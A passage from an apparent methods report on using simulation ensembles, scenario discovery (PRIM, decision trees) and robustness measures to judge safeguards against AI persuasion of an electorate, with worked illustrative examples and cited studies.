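Analysts can avoid this by adding a switch that selects one of the rival versions for each run. Pruyt, Auping and colleagues, in *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, describe doing this during the West African Ebola epidemic. In November 2014 they simulated several versions of a model, with uncertain accounts of how people's behaviour would respond to the disease, and projected between 17,000 and 40,000 cases by the end of the year. They considered these uncertain social responses crucial to the result. The Workbench can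 also combine every model with every future and policy, so three models would turn the 1,000 experiments into 3,000.

Social scientists have at least three rival accounts of how people influence one another, and the switch can select any of them. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, and a person at 0.4 meets someone else. When influence occurs, the person's opinion moves by a quarter of the distance between them. In the second and third accounts, the person tolerates differences of up to 0.15.

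| Account | What it assumes | New position after meeting someone at 0.5 | New position after meeting someone at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | People move toward anyone they meet | 0.425 | 0.325 |
| Listening only to similar people | People disregard anyone outside their tolerance | 0.425 | 0.4 |
| Moving away from distant people | People retreat from anyone outside their tolerance | 0.425 | 0.475 |

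Suppose a safeguard stops an AI system from showing people arguments far from their own views. Its effect depends on how people respond to such arguments. If people average their views with those they encounter, the safeguard removes a pull toward the middle and leaves them further apart. If people listen only to views similar to their own, it makes no difference, because they would have ignored the blocked arguments anyway. If people move away from distant views, it prevents polarization. *Polarization on Social Media* reports a similar result from simulations of personalised feeds, where shielding users from opinions unlike their own could raise or lower polarization, depending on how users respond to those opinions.

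Existing evidence does not settle which account is right. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, report "a dearth of empirical work" in a field full of theoretical models. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, found strong support for people moving toward each other's opinions, but none for retreat from people they disagreed with or disliked. Axelrod and colleagues, whose model relies on retreat, cite a field study in which people who saw opposing views on social media moved further away from those views, but accept that the evidence is mixed. An analyst could reasonably give more attention to the better-supported accounts, but dropping retreat altogether would be premature.

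### Two models of reduced contact

Axelrod and colleagues simulated 100 people whose opinions start in a bell curve around the centre. In each step one person picks another at random, and the chance that they interact falls with the distance *d* between their opinions:

$$P(\text{interact}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{d/E}$$

*E* stands for exposure. When it is high, people interact almost as readily with opponents as with allies. If the difference between two people's opinions is within a person's tolerance, that person's opinion moves toward the other's by a fraction of the distance between them. Otherwise, it moves away by the same fraction. The researchers measured polarization by the variance of opinions, which is largest when half the population sits at each extreme.

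Tolerance mattered most. At a tolerance of 0.35, about 90 moderates stayed in the centre for the whole simulation despite a few extremists. At 0.25, there were about 80 moderates at first, but repeated meetings with extremists on one side drove them to the other, and after a simulated 70 years nobody was left in the middle. At 0.3, exposure decided the outcome: the population split quickly into extreme camps when exposure was 0.15 or more, but a moderate majority survived for a long time when it was 0.1 or less. In this model, limiting contact with opposing views is a good policy for an intolerant population.

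Making people move less at each meeting mostly just slowed the process. A safeguard that weakens each persuasive message might have a similar effect, although the model contains no AI persuader. Slowing may be enough if the concern is a single vote next month, but it would not prevent polarization over decades.

Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention*, simulated 400 people with about 20 connections each, starting from two opposed camps. In their model, people are influenced only by views close enough to their own, and disagreement doesn't push them further away. An opinion fades toward neutral unless others reinforce it, and people on the same side push each other to stronger views. When the researchers temporarily cut the strength of all interactions by 20%, most people ended up with strong opinions on the same side,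 and the other camp did not return after the interactions were restored.

Their equations show why. Two camps can last only if

$$d < \kappa \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha d}{2}\right)$$

where *d* is now tolerance, *κ* is the overall strength of interaction and *α* is how controversial the issue is. With their settings (*d* = 0.7, *α* = 3 and *κ* about 1), the right-hand side is 0.78 and the camps survive. A 20% cut lowers it to 0.63, so they cannot. The one-sided state is stable both during the cut and at full strength, which is why the population stays there afterwards. By the same formula, which is an approximation, a 10% cut would leave the camps just intact. An analyst who tried only the 10% cut would miss the danger.

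A platform could also choose which side won. When Hata and colleagues cut interactions among people who agreed with a proposal by 20% and all other interactions by 10%, the majority ended up against it. They got the same result on a real network of Twitter followers, though the opinions were still simulated. The model covers a single issue, with a fixed network and users who all respond by the same rule.

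Axelrod's team limited contact with distant views, while Hata's team weakened all interactions at once. The teams also differ in what they count as a bad outcome. Scored by variance, the measure Axelrod's team used, the one-sided population in Hata's simulation would count as a success because everyone had moved closer together. A study of influence safeguards would therefore need to record how strong opinions become and which side gains, as well as how far apart people are.

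### Different rules behind the same behaviour

A model can reproduce past behaviour well and still mislead about policy. Isherwood, Koehler and Slater (2023), researchers at the MITRE Corporation, demonstrated this with a well-known simulation of rebellion in *Using Evolutionary Model Discovery to Develop Robust Policies*. In the original simulation, a citizen rebels when grievance outweighs the risk of arrest by a large enough margin. The researchers looked for other rules that would produce much the same rebellions.

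They first ran the original model 300 times and recorded the size of each rebellion, how long it lasted and the time until the next. They then used a genetic program, which creates new rules by recombining pieces of old ones, to search for alternative rules that produced a similar record. To set the standard for a match, they scored further runs of the original model against that record. They accepted the 23 rules that scored, on average, at least as well as the worst quarter of those runs.

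They then tested all 24 rules against two policies, hiring more police and improving the government's reputation. They crossed 51 levels of policing with 51 levels of perceived legitimacy and ran each combination 30 times for each rule, for a total of nearly 1.9 million runs. Populations following different rules had rebelled in much the same way, but they responded very differently to the policies. Five of the alternative rules don't include grievance, so improving the government's reputation had no effect on those populations. Under the original rule, nobody rebelled once legitimacy passed 0.85, however few police there were, but under some of the alternatives people still did.

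Isherwood and colleagues matched their rules to another simulation, not to records of real uprisings, and the program could only recombine pieces they had supplied. The method could still be useful for studying AI influence. Researchers could search for sets of rules about persuasion and forgetting that reproduce the measured decline in a chatbot's effect over several months, then test safeguards under each set. If sets that fit the measurements equally well predict different results for a safeguard, those measurements are not enough to determine whether it works.

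### Populations played by language models

Researchers can have a language model play simulated people instead of writing rules for them. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) built such a system with emergency planners at an American university. It simulates 12,278 people at an outdoor graduation ceremony during a disaster. Each has a short description and may belong to a family or other group. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, decides where people want to go and gives a reason, while conventional software moves them through the crowd.

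The planners could place police, close exits or rewrite an announcement during a run, then rewind and try something else. They could also question agents about their choices. In individual sessions, five planners created 14 simulations and made 259 changes over 593 rounds. One planner noticed that people who needed a ramp had to cross the whole stadium to reach it, even with a gunman present. The team had not raised this in its earlier discussion exercises.

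The planners also found faults. In the shooting scenario, agents gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. One planner questioned them and discovered that they were waiting for their group to agree on a destination. Another planner complained that the agents' answers were too alike. That fault could be serious in a simulation of persuasion, where thousands of agents might respond to a message in nearly the same way when a real population would divide.

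Li and colleagues did not compare the system with a discussion exercise that had no simulation, so their study cannot show how much the simulation added. They warn against treating the system's output as a calibrated forecast. Fourteen simulations that planners steered by hand are also very different from an RDM ensemble.

After the start, each round takes one or two seconds, so a run of 150 rounds takes roughly two and a half to five minutes, and 1,000 runs one after another would take about 42 to 83 hours. Rounds are this fast partly because the system calls the language model only when something changes for an agent, such as a new announcement or a nearby threat. In a simulation of persuasion, every conversation changes something, so this approach would probably save less time.

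### Cheap substitutes for expensive runs

When a full ensemble would take too much computation, analysts can train a fast approximation, called a surrogate or emulator. They run the full simulation on a well-spread sample of futures, fit a statistical model that predicts the results from the inputs, and check its predictions against runs they held back. The surrogate can then predict the results for the remaining futures. According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), this often reduces computation by several orders of magnitude.

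A surrogate can also replace the language model inside a simulation. For one of its comparisons, *APS* (2026) ran a million language-model agents, trained a neural network on their 8 million decisions, and used the network to simulate 10 million agents. A different language model, prompt or population would generally require new training data. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports a much cheaper approach, which reproduced eight published simulations for a few dollars of language-model calls in total. The approach aims to match the behaviour of the whole population, so it would be a poor guide to what happens to particular individuals.

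Surrogates have trouble with many inputs and with sudden jumps in output. Lyons (2022), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, tested one common type and found that it could need orders of magnitude fewer runs than direct sampling, but became impractical as the number of inputs grew. A refinement helped when the model's output was smooth enough, but the output of opinion models often is not. In Axelrod's model, a small change in tolerance makes the difference between a stable centre and none, and a surrogate may blur that boundary. Analysts would be wise to rerun the full simulation wherever the surrogate predicts that a safeguard is close to failing.

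### Why the share of failures is not a probability

In the illustrative eight-world grid, 37.5% of the futures fail with no safeguard. If an analyst instead draws a very large number of futures evenly from the same ranges, about 53% fail. If the analyst spaces the draws by ratio, so that reach is as likely to fall between 2% and 4% as between 10% and 20%, about 22% fail. All three cases use the same formula, ranges and failure threshold, and differ only in the sampling method, which was chosen for convenience.

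The switch between models has the same effect. Giving a third of the runs to each account of influence weights them equally in any total, even if nobody thinks they are equally likely. Adding a fourth account, in which people retreat from distant views, would raise the share of runs with polarization without adding any evidence about people.

If 5 of 100 repeats of a single future end in extreme polarization, 5% is a fair estimate of the chance of that outcome, provided that the model and its settings are right. The estimate does not measure how likely those settings are.

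Some conclusions do not depend on such percentages. Hata and colleagues ran each combination of settings from 100 different starting points and classed it as capable of polarization if at least one run ended in two camps. One such run is enough to show that polarization can happen under those assumptions, however the other 99 end.

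## Scenario discovery: finding where a safeguard fails

Scenario discovery uses a computer to search many possible futures for a short description of when a safeguard fails, such as "many people talk to the chatbot and the other side replies late". A thousand futures with ten factors each contain 10,000 input values, too many for a person to find the pattern by reading them. RAND researchers developed the method in the 2000s. Analysts start from the failures and work back to the conditions that produced them, whereas in ordinary scenario planning people write a few stories about the future and then consider how each would affect their plans.

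### Scoring a description

The analysts choose one policy, run it in every future, and mark each run as a success or a failure according to a cut-off. In the illustrative eight-world example, three worlds fail with no safeguard: HLH, HHL and HHH. (The letters stand for reach, effect and persistence.)

A description is a set of limits on the inputs. Limits on two inputs mark out a rectangle on a chart and limits on three mark out a box, so analysts say "box" however many inputs there are. They judge a box by two scores:

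$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all failures}} \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all runs inside the box}}$$

| Description (illustrative) | Worlds inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8 | 3 | 100% | 37.5% |
| High reach | 4 | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| High effect | 4 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| High persistence | 4 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
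| High reach and high effect | 2 | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| High reach and high persistence | 2 | 2 | 67% | 100% |

"High reach" catches every failure, along with one success, HLL. Adding a second limit excludes HLL but also misses one of the failures. The scores are the same whether the second limit is on effect or on persistence, so an analyst who reports only one of these descriptions has chosen it without evidence. The choice matters because the two descriptions suggest different safeguards. If the failures come from high reach with high effect, the developer might train the model to be less persuasive. If they come from high reach with high persistence, the developer might restrict political conversations only in the last days before the vote, when people have little time to drift back to their old views.

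Density depends on how the analysts sampled the futures, as does the share of failures in the whole ensemble. A density of 75% therefore doesn't mean that failure has a 75% chance when reach is high.

A description also has to be simple enough to use. In a slide presentation on the method, Lempert asks whether the number of scenarios and driving forces is small enough to understand. Researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity, so they usually count the limits in the description. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026), a comparison of search methods, repeats the scenario planner Peter Schwartz's advice to use at most three or four boxes, each built on two or three uncertainties.

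### Peeling away the successes

The eight-world example has few enough boxes to check by hand, but ten factors and a thousand runs give far too many, so most analysts use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). Friedman and Fisher (1999) designed it in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* to find combinations of inputs for which an output is unusually high or low. Outside policy, Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017) applied it to clinical data to find groups of patients with outstanding results. In scenario discovery, the output is whether a run failed.

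1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each factor, try cutting off a thin slice of runs at the low end, and then one at the high end. Ten factors give twenty possible cuts.
3. Make the cut that raises density the most.
4. Record the coverage and density of the smaller box, then go back to step 2. Stop when the box contains too few runs to be worth describing.
5. Try pasting thin slices back onto the edges of the final box, in case some earlier cut went too far, and keep any that improve it.
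6. Plot the coverage and density of all the recorded boxes. Density generally rises along this curve as coverage falls, and people choose the box that suits their purpose.

In the eight worlds, PRIM can make six cuts in the first round. Removing the low-reach worlds raises density from 37.5% to 75%, while removing either the low-effect or the low-persistence worlds raises it only to 50%, and the other three cuts lower it. PRIM therefore removes the low-reach worlds. In the next round, removing either the low-effect or the low-persistence worlds raises density to 100%. The software has to break the tie by some rule, and the analyst may never see the other box.

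Each cut in this example removes half the worlds because each factor has only two values. In a real ensemble, PRIM removes a few percent of the remaining runs at a time, typically 5% or 10%, which is why it is called patient. At 5% a time, it takes about 45 cuts to go from 1,000 runs to 100, so one poor cut does limited damage and later cuts can partly make up for it. A switch between rival models is an exception. If half the runs assume that people retreat from distant views, PRIM can only keep or drop those runs as a group.

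When one box leaves out many failures, analysts can set aside the runs inside it and search the rest. Suppose PRIM's first search of the eight worlds returns the box "high reach and high effect". A second search of the remaining six worlds returns "high reach and high persistence", which contains the missing failure, HLH. Together, the two boxes have 100% coverage and 100% density.

### Decision trees

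The main alternative to PRIM is a decision tree, usually built with an algorithm called CART (classification and regression trees). CART looks for the split, on one factor at one value, that best separates failures from successes. It then splits each part in the same way until the parts are nearly pure or the tree reaches a set depth. If the splits are roughly even, three or four successive splits reduce 1,000 runs to about 100.

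In the eight worlds, the tree splits first on reach, then splits the high-reach worlds on effect or persistence, which are again tied. If it splits on effect, it then has to split the two high-reach, low-effect worlds on persistence. It ends with two descriptions of failure, "high reach and high effect" and "high reach, low effect and high persistence". Both are accurate, but "low effect" is misleading because HLH fails in spite of its low effect. The condition is there only because the branches of a tree can't overlap, and someone reading quickly could conclude that being less persuasive makes a model dangerous.

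CART needs no human choices along the way, and its tree accounts for every run, including the successes. But it typically makes many splits, which makes the result harder to explain, and it appears to be less widely used for scenario discovery than PRIM.

### An example with 882 runs

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the full procedure in their 2010 article *Thinking Inside the Box*. Their data came from an energy model with nine uncertain inputs, including the supply of biomass (plant matter used for fuel), the cost of turning it into fuel, and how strongly demand responds to price. Of the 882 runs, 89 were of interest. The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis on the same data, with small numerical differences.

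| Description | Limits | Runs inside | Cases of interest inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0 | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Last box PRIM reached | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Box picked from the curve | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Same box with one limit dropped | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| Best box from a decision tree | 2 | 84 | 54 | 61% | 64% |
| Best two boxes from the tree | 2 each | 130 | 74 | 83% | 57% |

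Without intervention, PRIM kept cutting until only cases of interest remained, but the resulting box needed six limits and excluded half of those cases. The analysts chose a box from the curve that is less dense but that most people could remember. Its three limits describe runs in which biomass is scarce, its fallback price is high, and demand hardly responds to price. A second search among the other 787 runs found no box good enough to keep, so the 21 cases of interest in those runs, almost a quarter of all cases of interest, have no description.

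The tree's two best boxes also have limits on the fallback price and the response of demand, but none on the supply of biomass. Both methods used the same 882 runs, so an input's absence from a description is weak evidence that the input doesn't matter.

### Checks against chance

PRIM tries a large number of cuts, and some will look good by luck. Bryant and Lempert proposed two checks.

One is resampling, in which the software repeats the search several times on random parts of the data and counts how often each input gets a limit in boxes of similar coverage or density. In the tutorial's ten repeats, supply, price and demand got a limit every time. The cost of making the fuel got one nine times, two other inputs got one twice, and the remaining three never did.

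The other check is the quasi-p-value, which estimates how easily a useless limit could have done as well. Take a box with *n* runs, *h* of them of interest, and let *q* be the density the box would have without the limit. If the limit only removed runs at random, the chance of finding at least *h* cases of interest among the *n* would be

$$\sum_{k=h}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

For the limit on fuel cost, *n* is 87, *h* is 67 and *q* is 68/95, or about 0.72. A useless limit would leave about 62 cases of interest on average, and 67 or more about 16% of the time. For each of the other three limits, that probability is below one in 100,000. The tutorial therefore drops the limit on fuel cost, even though it passed the resampling check nine times out of ten. Dropping it adds eight runs, only one of which is of interest.

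The value is called "quasi" because the algorithm chose the limit from the same runs that the test uses, which makes the test too generous. The test also becomes easier to pass as the number of runs grows, and an analyst can always add more runs.

Sometimes resampling gives no clear answer. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) gives an example with the same nine inputs, where each input came up in 50% to 70% of the repeats at similar coverage. Kwakkel presents this as a sign of overfitting, meaning PRIM has fitted accidents of the sample. His remedy is to run PRIM separately on every combination of one input, two inputs, three inputs and so on, throw out boxes with a limit that fails the quasi-p-value test, and keep those that no other box beats. This would also help with the tie in the eight worlds, because a search limited to reach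 and effect finds one of the tied boxes and a search limited to reach and persistence finds the other, so the analyst sees both.

Neither check tests whether the model is right. A box can pass both because of a mistake in the model that affects every run.

### Failures that do not fit one box

A safeguard can fail for unrelated reasons. Limits on new accounts, for instance, might fail if a single conversation is extremely persuasive, or if the people running a campaign move to another company's model. A single box covering both kinds of failure would also include many cases where the safeguard works.

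Setting aside the first box and searching again often deals with this, but PRIM may have trouble finding a good first box. It always makes the cut that looks best at that step, so it may miss a better box that requires a less promising cut first. Suppose a safeguard fails whenever two factors are both high or both low. Half the runs then fail at any given value of either factor, so no first cut looks better than any other, and chance decides which of the two regions PRIM finds first.

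Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, run PRIM many times with randomly selected inputs and combine the resulting boxes, a method called bagging. On three published cases, the combined boxes overfit less than ordinary PRIM and performed better on new data. The method also handled a mix of numerical and categorical inputs better, which is useful for influence models that switch between theories. However, a combination of many boxes is probably harder to explain than a single box.

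Slanted and curved edges cause a different problem because a box can't match them exactly, so it misses some failures, includes some successes, or both. In the illustrative model with persistence fixed at 0.5, a future fails when reach times effect is above 0.5%. At a reach of 20%, any effect above 2.5% causes failure, but at 10% the effect has to be above 5%. The box "reach above 10% and effect above 5%" contains only failures, but misses a future with 20% reach and a 3% effect. Widening the box to include that future also brings in successes, such as 11% reach with a 3% effect.

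Analysts can rotate the inputs before the search, so that PRIM cuts along a combination of factors. With reach and effect on logarithmic scales, the curve in this example becomes a straight slanted line, which one combined input can follow exactly. Here the combined input has a plain meaning, the share of the electorate whose choice changes right after the conversation. Combined inputs are not usually this easy to interpret. Ter Horst and colleagues give a made-up example of such a rule, 0.6 times GDP growth minus 0.4 times fuel price plus 1.2 times investment risk, which a minister would probably find hard to act on. Uncertain Futures, a guide to planning methods, lists a variant that restricts the rotation to keep the result readable.

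A single rotation also can't follow an edge that changes direction. Ter Horst and colleagues therefore tested a decision tree that can slant each split differently. They built eight artificial shapes with slanted or curved edges, including a star, a barbell and a saddle, so they knew the correct answer in advance. The new tree did not outperform PRIM and CART, although they had expected its slanted splits to follow these edges better.

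### The cut-off between success and failure

All of these descriptions depend on where the analysts draw the line between success and failure, and moving it can change them even when nothing about the AI or the voters changes. In the eight worlds, the line is at 0.25% of the electorate. If the analysts raise it to 0.35%, HLH passes. "High reach and high effect" then covers both remaining failures and no successes, so the description no longer needs persistence. If they lower it to 0.12% instead, LHH fails too. "High reach", "high effect" and "high persistence" then each have 75% coverage and 75% density, so reach no longer describes the failures better than the other two.

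Analysts should at least repeat the search with several cut-offs. They can also sort the runs into more than two classes and describe each class separately. If harm above 0.35% counts as severe and harm between 0.12% and 0.35% as borderline, the severe worlds are the ones with high reach and high effect. The borderline worlds, LHH and HLH, both have high persistence.

*Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering* (Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser, 2024) goes further and forms the classes from how several outcomes develop over time. Its example is a fictional protest movement that might turn violent. In the model, people become active protesters, gain experience, and eventually tire and leave. A large enough core of experienced protesters keeps the movement going. The paper points out that public safety is an ongoing task with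 no end state, so the last day of a simulation is a poor test of a policy. The same is true of some influence safeguards. If half the population held a false belief for a year and then dropped it, analysts who looked only at the final month would count the safeguard as a success.

People may also disagree about what to measure. Gerst, Wang and Borsuk (2013), in *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change*, argue that a single cut-off on a single measure can be a barrier when decision makers rank their goals differently. They developed a version of scenario discovery that uses several outcomes at once and tested it on an agent-based model of economic growth, energy technology and carbon emissions. A simpler approach is to run the search once for each measure, so the health ministry and the civil liberties group each get a description of the failures they care about.

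### Two agent-based models from Delft

Most influence models would be agent-based, with simulated people who affect one another. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have applied scenario discovery to agent-based models, though not to models of AI persuasion.

Greeven, Kraan and colleagues (2016), in *The Emergence of Climate Change Mitigation Action by Society*, simulated five governments with 100 citizens each from 2000 to 2100. Citizens cut their emissions if they worry enough about the future, and they pressure their governments by voting. Governments negotiate and impose what they agree on. Climate disasters strike at random. The researchers drew 1,000 futures and ran each one 100 times. The 100,000 runs took about three and a half hours on a 12-core workstation.

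They then used PRIM, which works just as well for successes as for failures, to find the futures in which society had cut emissions by more than 35% by 2100. This happened when the climate and the economy were both highly sensitive, when disasters made people cut their emissions more, and when governments negotiated cooperatively. The last two conditions were switches between rival theories. In some versions of the model, disasters made people less willing to cut emissions because they wanted to spend on protection instead, and in some versions governments could free-ride on the efforts of others. PRIM can therefore show that a result depends on which theory is right.

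The conditions that Greeven and colleagues report from PRIM do not include how far ahead people look. Yet emissions differed greatly between 1,000 futures with an average horizon of 10 years and 1,000 with an average horizon of 40, and the researchers' conclusion lists the horizon among the critical factors but leaves out disasters. As with the energy data, a box alone does not list everything that matters. Greeven and colleagues concede that their two final stories, of strong and weak climate action, may not be particularly surprising, but they value them for condensing so many possible futures into two.

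In the master's thesis *Reading Between the Boxes*, Sher (2024) applied scenario discovery to a model of households and firms adapting to climate change in a coastal economy. Sher was looking for tipping points, such as conditions under which people rapidly leave the coast. Scenario discovery identifies the region of inputs that produces each kind of behaviour, and the borders between regions are candidate tipping points. Sher found a set of possible tipping points for population change, but calls the work very preliminary.

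The thesis is most useful for its warning about averages. Analysts usually average the repeated runs of each future before marking it as a success or failure, as Greeven and colleagues did. Sher concludes that this is unsuitable for complex agent-based models because it can hide distinct kinds of behaviour. Suppose analysts run a safeguard 20 times in one future. The harm dies out in ten runs but reaches 0.4% of the electorate in the other ten. The average is 0.2%, below the 0.25% cut-off, so the future counts as a success even though half the runs failed. For influence models, where a small early majority can snowball, it would be safer to mark a future as a failure if more than a set share of its runs fail.

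Running time would be a problem for populations played by language models. At the speed of the graduation-ceremony simulation, 100,000 runs one after another would take roughly six months to a year. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019) combine PRIM with a surrogate model in *REDS* and report better boxes from the same number of full runs.

### Using the description to design a safeguard

Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, explains that knowing the conditions for failure lets decision makers prepare hedges against them. Every failure in the eight worlds has high reach, so a designer would look first at limiting how many people have persuasive conversations with the AI. Under the formula, harm stays below the cut-off as long as reach is under 3.3% of the electorate, even with the high values of effect and persistence. If reach stayed at 20%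 and the developer made the model less persuasive instead, the same protection would require an effect below 1.7%, which is under the low end of its range. A limit on reach would also prevent honest conversations, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the comparison of policies.

Reach matters most in this example partly because it has the widest range. Its high value is ten times its low value, compared with five times for effect and three times for persistence. If reach ran from 10% to 20% instead, four worlds would fail, and all three factors would be tied at 75% coverage and 75% density. Somebody should therefore check where the ranges came from before a designer builds a safeguard around a box. The range for reach is wide because there is hardly any evidence about it, so a developer with money for one more study would probably learn most by finding out how many people have persuasive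 conversations with an AI.

The description is also more useful if it uses quantities that somebody can observe. Sher suggests choosing inputs that policymakers can control, or describing the tipping points by what happens inside the system. A developer can't see how tolerant a population is of opposing views, but can count how many accounts hold long political conversations in the month before a vote, and that count can later serve as a trigger. If the box instead covers the cases where people retreat from distant views, the developer has nothing to count, and needs either an experiment on how people respond to such views or a safeguard that works whether they retreat or not.

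## Comparing safeguards by robustness

A strict enough limit on reach would prevent every failure in the illustrative eight-world example, but a milder safeguard might do nearly as well and block fewer honest conversations. Analysts compare such options with a robustness measure, a rule that turns a policy's results across all futures into one number. They have about a dozen measures to choose from, and the choice can change which policy scores best on the same runs.

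### Losses in the eight worlds

Suppose the developer in the example is choosing between doing nothing, adding a message safeguard and adding a reach safeguard. The message safeguard makes the model less persuasive, cutting the effect of each conversation to 40% of its original value. The reach safeguard restricts long political conversations, cutting reach to 15% of its original value.

Each safeguard has a cost, which covers everything the parties dislike about it, including the honest persuasion it blocks. In the example, cost and harm are both in percentage points of the electorate. The reach safeguard has a cost of 0.20, meaning that the parties consider its drawbacks as bad as the AI changing the choices of 0.20% of the electorate. The message safeguard has a cost of 0.05. An option's loss is its harm plus its cost. In HHL, for instance, the harm with no safeguard is 0.50, so the loss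 with the message safeguard is 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.25.

The table lists the worlds from mildest to worst. The number in brackets is the option's regret, which is its loss minus the loss of the best option in that world.

| World (illustrative) | No safeguard | Message safeguard | Reach safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 0.010 (0) | 0.054 (0.044) | 0.202 (0.192) |
| LLH | 0.030 (0) | 0.062 (0.032) | 0.205 (0.175) |
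| LHL | 0.050 (0) | 0.070 (0.020) | 0.208 (0.158) |
| HLL | 0.100 (0.010) | 0.090 (0) | 0.215 (0.125) |
| LHH | 0.150 (0.040) | 0.110 (0) | 0.223 (0.113) |
| HLH | 0.300 (0.130) | 0.170 (0) | 0.245 (0.075) |
| HHL | 0.500 (0.250) | 0.250 (0) | 0.275 (0.025) |
| HHH | 1.500 (1.075) | 0.650 (0.225) | 0.425 (0) |

Doing nothing is best in the three mildest worlds, the message safeguard in the next four, and the reach safeguard only in HHH. The developer therefore has to decide how much weight to give each world.

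### Four measures and the attitudes behind them

In the formulas, *L<sub>ij</sub>* is the loss of option *i* in world *j*, and *n* is the number of worlds.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each option by its worst result and choosing the option whose worst result is least bad:

$$\min_i \max_j L_{ij}$$

The reach safeguard ranks first because it has the smallest worst loss, 0.425. This rule suits people who think that one disaster would outweigh any number of good outcomes. It counts only each option's worst world, not the other seven, so the reach safeguard still ranks first even though its loss in LLL is about 20 times that of doing nothing.

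Leonard Savage's rule applies the same caution to regret:

$$\min_i \max_j \left( L_{ij} - \min_k L_{kj} \right)$$

Minimax regret suits a decision maker who must later answer to critics who know the outcome. It also counts overreaction as a mistake. The reach safeguard's largest regret is 0.192, in LLL, where the developer would have restricted conversations while preventing almost no harm. The message safeguard's largest regret is 0.225, in HHH, so the reach safeguard is slightly better by this criterion.

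That result is fragile. If the reach safeguard cost 0.22, its largest regret would be 0.212 and the message safeguard's would be 0.205, so the message safeguard would win. At that cost, the winner also depends on whether doing nothing is an option, even though neither side would pick it. If a new law ruled it out, the message safeguard would become the best option in the mild worlds, so the reach safeguard's largest regret would fall to 0.168 and it would win again. A party could therefore change the outcome by proposing an option it doesn't want.

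The equal-weight average goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, and treats every world as equally likely:

$$\min_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_j L_{ij}$$

The message safeguard has the lowest average loss, at 0.182. The average uses every result, but like the share of failures, it depends on which worlds are included. The parties can avoid some of this difficulty by asking how likely HHH would have to be for the reach safeguard to have the lower average. If the other seven worlds stay equally likely, HHH would have to be more than about 33% likely. People who can't agree on a probability for HHH may still agree that it is below 33%.

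Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, shows that Wald's rule and the average can lead to very different choices. A stranger leaves sealed envelopes on a doorstep, and the finder may open only one. One envelope contains either 201 or 202 Australian dollars. Another contains either 2 dollars or a much larger sum, possibly millions. Under Wald's rule, the finder chooses the first envelope because it guarantees at least 201 dollars. A finder who compares averages chooses the second, even though it may contain only 2.

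The last of the four measures counts the worlds in which an option meets a standard *t*:

$$\max_i \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,j : L_{ij} \le t\,\}$$

A satisficing measure of robustness follows Herbert Simon's observation that decision makers often look for an option that meets their requirements rather than the best one. It suits a regulator with a fixed limit to enforce. But it doesn't measure how badly an option fails, so a loss just above the limit counts the same as a catastrophe.

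### What counts as good enough

The measures give the following results. The standard can apply to harm alone or to the whole loss, so the last measure appears twice.

| Measure (illustrative) | No safeguard | Message safeguard | Reach safeguard | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.330 | 0.182 | 0.250 | Message |
| Worst loss | 1.500 | 0.650 | 0.425 | Reach |
| Largest regret | 1.075 | 0.225 | 0.192 | Reach |
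| Worlds with harm within 0.25 | 5 | 7 | 8 | Reach |
| Worlds with loss within 0.22 | 5 | 6 | 4 | Message |

A standard based only on harm favours the strongest safeguard because it leaves out cost. A complete ban on the model would also pass in all eight worlds. Under a standard of 0.22 for loss, which includes cost, the reach safeguard drops from first place to last because its cost alone uses up almost the whole allowance.

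Any of the three options can win, depending on the standard for loss. At 0.05, doing nothing passes in three worlds and the safeguards pass in none. At 0.22, the message safeguard wins. At 0.45, the reach safeguard passes in all eight worlds, the message safeguard in seven and doing nothing in six. Someone who sees the results before setting the standard can therefore choose the winner. The parties would do better to agree on the standard before the runs, or to publish the results for a range of standards.

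### Why measures disagree

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) breaks every robustness measure into three choices. Analysts first choose what to count in each future, such as the raw result, the regret, or whether the option passes. They then choose which futures to use, from the single worst one to all of them, and finally how to combine the results, for example by averaging them or measuring how widely they vary. Wald's rule counts the same thing as the average but uses different futures, and it differs from Savage's rule only in what it counts.

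McPhail and colleagues tested ten measures on three water-planning problems. They compared 72 plans for supplying water to southern Adelaide in 125 futures, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy in 28 futures, and 11 flood-protection plans for the Waas, an imaginary Dutch river, in 3,000 futures. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures ranked the plans in the same order. The table shows the share of pairs on which some of the measures agreed. Peakedness describes how consistent a plan's results are, not how good they are.

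| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Average and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
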